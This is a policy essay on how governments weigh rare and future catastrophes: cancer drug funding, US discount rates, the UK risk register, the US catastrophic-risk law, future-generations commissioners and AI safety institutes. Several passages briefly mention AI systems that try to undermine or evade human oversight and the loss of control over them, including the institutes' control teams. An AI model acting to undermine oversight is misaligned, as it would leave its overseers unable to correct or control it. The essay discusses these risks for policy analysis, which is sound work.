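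Stories about individual patients may have helped to create the fund, but the government had other reasons too. A 2010 review had found that Britain's use of new cancer drugs was about 45% of the average in similar countries. Drug companies also stood to gain from the fund, while the patients who would lose had no way of knowing who they were. Mancur Olson's theory would therefore also predict a fund like this one.

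Ministers also seem to have misjudged public opinion. The documents that set up the fund assumed that the public valued health gains for cancer patients up to twice as much as gains for others, according to *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*. That review found that people do see cancer as special, but the few studies in which people had to choose between patients didn't consistently show a preference for those with cancer.

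By 2015 everyone involved agreed that the fund was unsustainable. It closed in March 2016 and reopened that July in a new form. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *England's Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients'* (2017) describes how the new fund works with NICE and pays for promising drugs for a limited time while doctors collect more evidence about them. It no longer pays for drugs that NICE has rejected.

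### Covid policy as rescue

Governments also spent heavily on Covid-19 without first working out the cost per QALY. März and colleagues argue that mass vaccination, testing and the distribution of protective equipment were consistent with the rule of rescue, because concerns about efficiency had little influence on these decisions.

März and colleagues argue that these measures could count as rescue even though they protected people who weren't yet ill. They cite Weyma Lübbe's argument that a rescue is urgent because it is the last chance to prevent a death, whether or not the death is near. A doctor, for example, should treat skin cancer as an emergency before it spreads. For someone over 85, who had a more than 25% chance of dying if infected, the last good opportunity for a rescue came before infection. They add that people had seen so many critically ill patients that they may have thought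 of future patients as identifiable too.

They don't claim that the rule was the main reason for the spending, and the evidence wouldn't support that claim. They expect economists to find that many of the measures were good value, in which case governments didn't need the rule of rescue to justify them. Officials also lacked reliable data on how the disease spread and had to act before anyone could produce a proper economic evaluation, so they may have ignored estimates of cost-effectiveness simply because there weren't any good ones.

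Lübbe's argument could also apply to AI. If the next few years are the last chance to prevent an AI catastrophe, preventing it is a rescue, however long the catastrophe takes to arrive. But this interpretation drops the distinction between identified and statistical victims, so it can't also support giving priority to people whose names we know.

### Could the same method work for AI?

Publishing criteria and fixing a budget made it possible to estimate how much health other patients lost when governments made exceptions, as they still did. The York economists could tell ministers roughly how many QALYs other patients were losing because of the Cancer Drugs Fund, and which diseases those patients were likely to have. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI policy, partly because no single budget covers both deepfakes and catastrophic risk.

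A harder problem is that health agencies rely on measured effects. The median drug in Naci and colleagues' study gave each patient an extra 0.49 QALYs, an estimate based on clinical trials and other patient data. The same method can produce a target for AI safety but can't show whether a programme has met it.

Britain's AI Security Institute has a planned budget of £66 million for 2025/26. To match the NHS at £15,000 per QALY, it would have to save 4,400 QALYs on average with that money. If Britain's 69 million people have an average of 35 QALYs left, the institute would need to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 550,000. This target seems modest, though no trial could detect such a small change, and nobody has measured the risk itself.

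Funding the institute for a few years while collecting evidence, as the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund does with new drugs, wouldn't solve the problem either. Doctors can record whether patients on a new drug live longer, but officials would learn very little about the institute's work from five years without a catastrophe.

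## Public bodies that plan for rare and future catastrophes

To stop officials from neglecting disasters that have never happened, governments have rewritten the rules for valuing future benefits, ranked dangers by likelihood and impact, appointed people to speak for later generations, and hired scientists to test AI models. Some of these efforts now cover catastrophic AI risk, but very few can force an AI company or a minister to act.

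### The price of the future in American regulation

A regulator who discounts future benefits steeply will turn down rules that one who discounts them less would accept. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office, sets the discount rates. Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, explains that since 1993 federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, and that OMB oversees this work. OMB can send a rule back to the agency that wrote it, and its instructions for the analysis are in Circular A-4.

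The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told US agencies to discount future costs and benefits twice, at 3% and at 7% a year. The lower rate reflects how people trade present consumption for later consumption, and the higher rate reflects what private investment earns. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2% and added guidance on catastrophic risk. The rate for more distant effects fell gradually, from 2.0% for effects before 2080 to 1.1% for effects around 2170, according to a summary on the American Economic Association's website.

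The discount rate falls over longer periods because nobody knows the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A dollar received in 100 years is worth 37 cents today at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is 18.5 cents, which is what a constant rate of 1.7% would give. Over ten years, the same averaging gives a rate of 3.5%. The low rate matters more as the delay grows because the dollar's value at the high rate becomes too small to add much to the average.

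How much this matters depends on when the danger would occur. Using cautious figures, Shulman and Thornley estimated that their programme against global catastrophes would save American lives worth $1.27 trillion and cost less than $400 billion. They assumed the benefits would arrive after ten years.

| Discount rate | Present value if the benefits arrive after 10 years | Present value if they arrive after 50 years |
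|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.04 trillion | $472 billion |
| 3% | $945 billion | $290 billion |
| 7% | $646 billion | $43 billion |

The programme is worth its cost at every discount rate if the delay is ten years, but if the delay is 50 years, it is clearly worth its cost only at 2%. OMB's choice of rate therefore matters little to anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe, if it happens, will happen soon.

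The 2% rate didn't last. OMB had taken public comments on its draft and sent it to eight peer reviewers, including Cordes (2026). According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version within two weeks of taking office that January. By then, the revision had applied to new proposals for about 11 months and to other final rules for about one month.

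In April, OMB's director did the same for federal spending programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) brought back guidance from 1992, which has a standard discount rate of 7%. Trump's order also made agencies offset the cost of new rules by removing old ones, and OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* uses the 7% rate to add up those costs and savings. The total covers costs and cost savings but not other benefits, so a rule that prevented a catastrophe would appear in it only as a cost.

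None of this has affected catastrophic AI risk much so far, because there have been almost no rules to assess. Congress has not told any agency to write safety rules for frontier models, and OMB doesn't review state laws. A low discount rate can only help a rule that an agency has already drafted.

The EPA has since made a bigger change than adjusting the rate. ABC News (2026) reported in January that the agency would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules for fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, replied that it would "still be considering lives saved" when setting limits. But suppose a rule costs $1 billion and prevents 200 deaths. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, the benefits are $2 billion, twice the cost. Without that value, readers have no dollar total for the benefits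 to compare with the cost.

Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* argues that regulators have always worked with uncertain estimates and the EPA has abandoned its own guidelines. Newsday quotes Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method of pricing health risks, as saying that the affected rules account for "a dominant share" of the mortality benefits of recent EPA regulations. He called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented".

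The EPA's decision covers only two pollutants, but its reasoning would count far more heavily against spending on AI safety. Researchers have decades of data on fine particles and death rates, whereas estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from expert judgment. An agency that counted a benefit only when it was confident of the size would in effect treat the AI risk as zero.

### Britain's risk register

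Cost-benefit rules apply only once somebody has proposed a measure. A risk register is meant to work earlier, by making officials list what could go wrong before a disaster or a campaign draws attention to it. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country, and is mainly for emergency planners and businesses.

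The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess risks. For each risk, they describe the worst plausible version, leaving out "highly unlikely extremes". They score its likelihood from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), over two years for malicious acts and five years for everything else. They also score its impact from 1 to 5, based on the worst of seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, the economy and essential services. A new pandemic scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood (a 5–25% chance).

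An AI catastrophe would fit on the likelihood scale. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century comes to about 0.5% over five years if the risk is constant, which would score 2. The impact scale is less suitable because a national power cut and a loss of drinking water already get the maximum score, so human extinction couldn't score any higher. Human extinction may also be one of the extremes that officials leave out.

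The register uses this method to score "acute" risks, which are sudden events. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it separately. AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. BBC News' *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that the entry warned of misinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has a longer entry on AI, which covers biased decisions, fraud, images of child abuse, lost jobs, an arms race and the design of biological weapons, but not loss of human control.

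The label "chronic" suits the gradual collapse in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, but not a highly capable system that suddenly escapes its developer's control. Emergency planners who rely on the register would have no scenario for such an escape.

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next edition of the national risk register would include loss of control over AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) replied for the Cabinet Office that the science and technology department's AI risk register already included such scenarios. The July edition of the national register added seven risks, including interference in democracy and a cyber attack on water supplies, but did not add loss of control.

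It is difficult to tell how much difference a high ranking makes. Defence Online's (2026) report on the new edition mentions about £1 billion for pandemic preparedness and £1.83 billion for biosecurity centres. Pandemics rank near the top of the register, but ministers already knew the danger from living through Covid-19, so the ranking may not explain the spending. A high ranking also does not ensure a good plan. Before Covid-19 the government had a strategy for pandemic influenza, but CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, notes in *Risk management in the UK* that the strategy contained no plans for a lockdown. CSER also complained that there was no mechanism for checking whether departments' plans were adequate.

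### An American law about global catastrophe

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in 2022, has a much longer horizon. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes its definition of a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The act ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of such risks that covers the next 30 years. It listed six sources: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. PolicyRisk, a website about legislation, says the government must also use the findings in its emergency plans.

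The department gave the work to RAND, a research organisation. For the natural hazards, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) could use the geological record. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid about three kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in ten million years. The chance over 30 years is therefore about 1 in 500 for a supereruption and about 3 in a million for such an impact.

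They gave no probability for an AI catastrophe, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain". AI is too new to have a record, and they doubted that a structured survey of experts would help when the experts lack evidence too. They also thought comparing such different dangers by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They added that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean a low probability.

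Willis and colleagues set out how each disaster could unfold and where somebody could intervene, rather than giving probabilities. AI could make nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, destabilise governments and infrastructure, or leave humans disempowered. They list possible measures, including human oversight of decisions in high-risk areas, keeping the ability to modify or withdraw a system, and pausing development until safety protocols exist. But AI is the only one of the six hazards with no measures listed under response and recovery. Its entry there is "not applicable", because nobody knows what the disaster would look like.

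Willis and colleagues advise governments to write plans when "adequate evidence" supports the assessment of a risk, and to fund research when it doesn't. This is sensible for supervolcanoes, because a decade of research is short compared with the 15,000-year interval between eruptions, but an AI catastrophe might happen before that much research is done. They partly address this problem by also recommending strategies that would work reasonably well in many different futures when research can't remove the uncertainty.

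Public bodies can plan a response to a catastrophe without an estimate of its probability. A RAND study of loss-of-control emergencies, commissioned by the British government, was published in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, the study recommended that governments and developers agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it, that governments consider mandatory reporting, and that developers prepare ways to contain a system quickly.

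The 2022 act produced an official assessment that includes AI, but it gave nobody power over AI developers. FEMA has also had other matters to deal with. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a council set up by Trump spent from January 2025 to May 2026 reviewing the agency's operations, staffing and alleged political bias.

### Speaking for later generations

Wales and Finland have tried to address a different problem, which is that people not yet born can't vote. A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise them and review what they do. Public bodies must either follow the commissioner's recommendations or publish their reasons for not doing so.

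The best-known test came in 2019. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had argued against a new stretch of motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. A planning inspector recommended building it, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, refused. He cited the cost and said he gave more weight to the environmental damage than the inspector had. Howe may well have influenced how he weighed the environmental damage, but the cost alone might have been enough to stop the road.

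Courts have done little to strengthen the law. When campaigners used it to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge thought its wording was too general and aspirational to create a duty that a court could enforce.

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all members of parliament. Once in each electoral term the government must report to parliament on long-term questions, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also studies new technology, and in 2021 it questioned an AI language model at a hearing. But it seldom handles bills, so it is hard to name a law that would be different without it. Any influence it has probably comes from what its members learn and repeat elsewhere in parliament.

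Neither model fits catastrophic AI risk very well. The Welsh duty could affect how a council uses AI to assess benefit claims, but not how a company in California trains a frontier model. More fundamentally, representing future people helps only if they are the ones being neglected. If a catastrophe could come within ten years, future generations still have a great deal to lose, but nearly all its potential victims are already alive, and most of the adults among them can vote.

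### AI institutes

In 2023, ministers who wanted to regulate frontier models knew little about them except what the developers chose to say. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute that November, at the first international summit on AI safety, to give the government its own experts. According to the House of Lords Library, two of the institute's teams work on loss of control. The control team designs and tests safeguards against AI systems that try to undermine oversight, such as having people audit behaviour that a monitoring system has flagged. The alignment team funds research on making systems follow human intentions, preferably by methods that need little human supervision.

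The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, dropping bias from the institute's concerns but keeping this work. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the same year, and the Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. Singapore's institute has kept "safety" in its name, and its *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes assessing the risk of loss of control and controlling highly capable systems among its research priorities.

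The turn towards security has therefore reduced attention to present harms more than to catastrophic ones, at least in Britain. It could still narrow the work on catastrophe, because security agencies are used to looking for an enemy, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen, and may overlook an AI system that escapes control by accident. British security officials don't seem to have overlooked this risk, though. In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, included AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future threats.

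The institutes have changed some decisions on a small scale. In 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI had invited the testing. The British government said in January 2025 that it intended to give its institute a basis in law, but had not published a bill by the end of the year.

Governments also share expertise. The 30 countries at the 2023 summit commissioned an international report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, in January 2025, distinguished passive from active loss of control. Control is lost passively when people stop supervising AI because it is too fast or opaque, because they trust it too much, or because competitors have already stopped, and actively when a system works to undermine supervision. The reviewers of the *International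 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) included RAND as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, which both work largely on present harms. Governments can learn from the report what scientists agree on, but it doesn't recommend policies.

In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't oblige them to agree, and governments would have to decide whether the overseers could inspect a model or only ask about it.

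### Who has to comply

Most of these institutions can demand an explanation at best.

| Institution | Who has a duty | What happens if they don't comply |
|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4 | Federal agencies writing major rules | OMB can return the rule |
| US catastrophic risk act | Homeland Security and FEMA | Congress can question officials or change their budgets |
| Welsh commissioner | Welsh public bodies | They must publish reasons for rejecting a recommendation |
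| Finnish committee | The government, once a term | Parliament can criticise it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody, as of January 2026 | A company can refuse access |
| EU AI Office | Developers of the most powerful models | The European Commission can fine them |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's duties on model developers. The act lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models and, from August 2026, fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

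A binding rule can be easier to abolish than an advisory post. OMB's 2% discount rate bound the agencies it covered, but a new president removed it with one order. Wales's Future Generations Commissioner can't block anything, but only a new law can abolish the post. A lasting policy on catastrophic AI risk would need both an enforceable duty and a legislature unwilling to repeal it.

Some people would welcome this difficulty because they object that such bodies protect speculative priorities from voters. The commissioner is unelected, and she can't ask the unborn whether she has understood their interests. An expert who thinks AI may kill everyone could use a seat on such a body to win an argument he had lost in public. Coleman and colleagues' respondents ranked extinction as a lower priority than healthcare and education, and a government that wants to respect that ranking shouldn't let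 people who reject it make the decision.

Defenders reply that voters often want an outcome that elections don't deliver. Most Americans in Gilens and colleagues' survey preferred prevention to relief, although relief is what wins votes in practice. Legislatures already delegate decisions where short-term incentives are bad, for example by letting central banks set interest rates. An adviser who can only publish a report or ask for reasons takes no decision away from anyone and, if anything, helps voters learn more about what their government has chosen to neglect.

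This is a good defence of advisory bodies, but a weaker one of bodies with binding powers, because the comparison with central banks fails. Voters can see whether prices are rising and blame the bank. In most years, though, there would be no catastrophe whether an AI regulator was excellent or useless, so voters couldn't judge it by results. They could judge it by smaller things, such as whether its tests find flaws that developers had missed, or whether the abilities it warned about appear when it said they would. A legislature could also grant the regulator its powers for five years at a time, and renew them only if the regulator had such a record.
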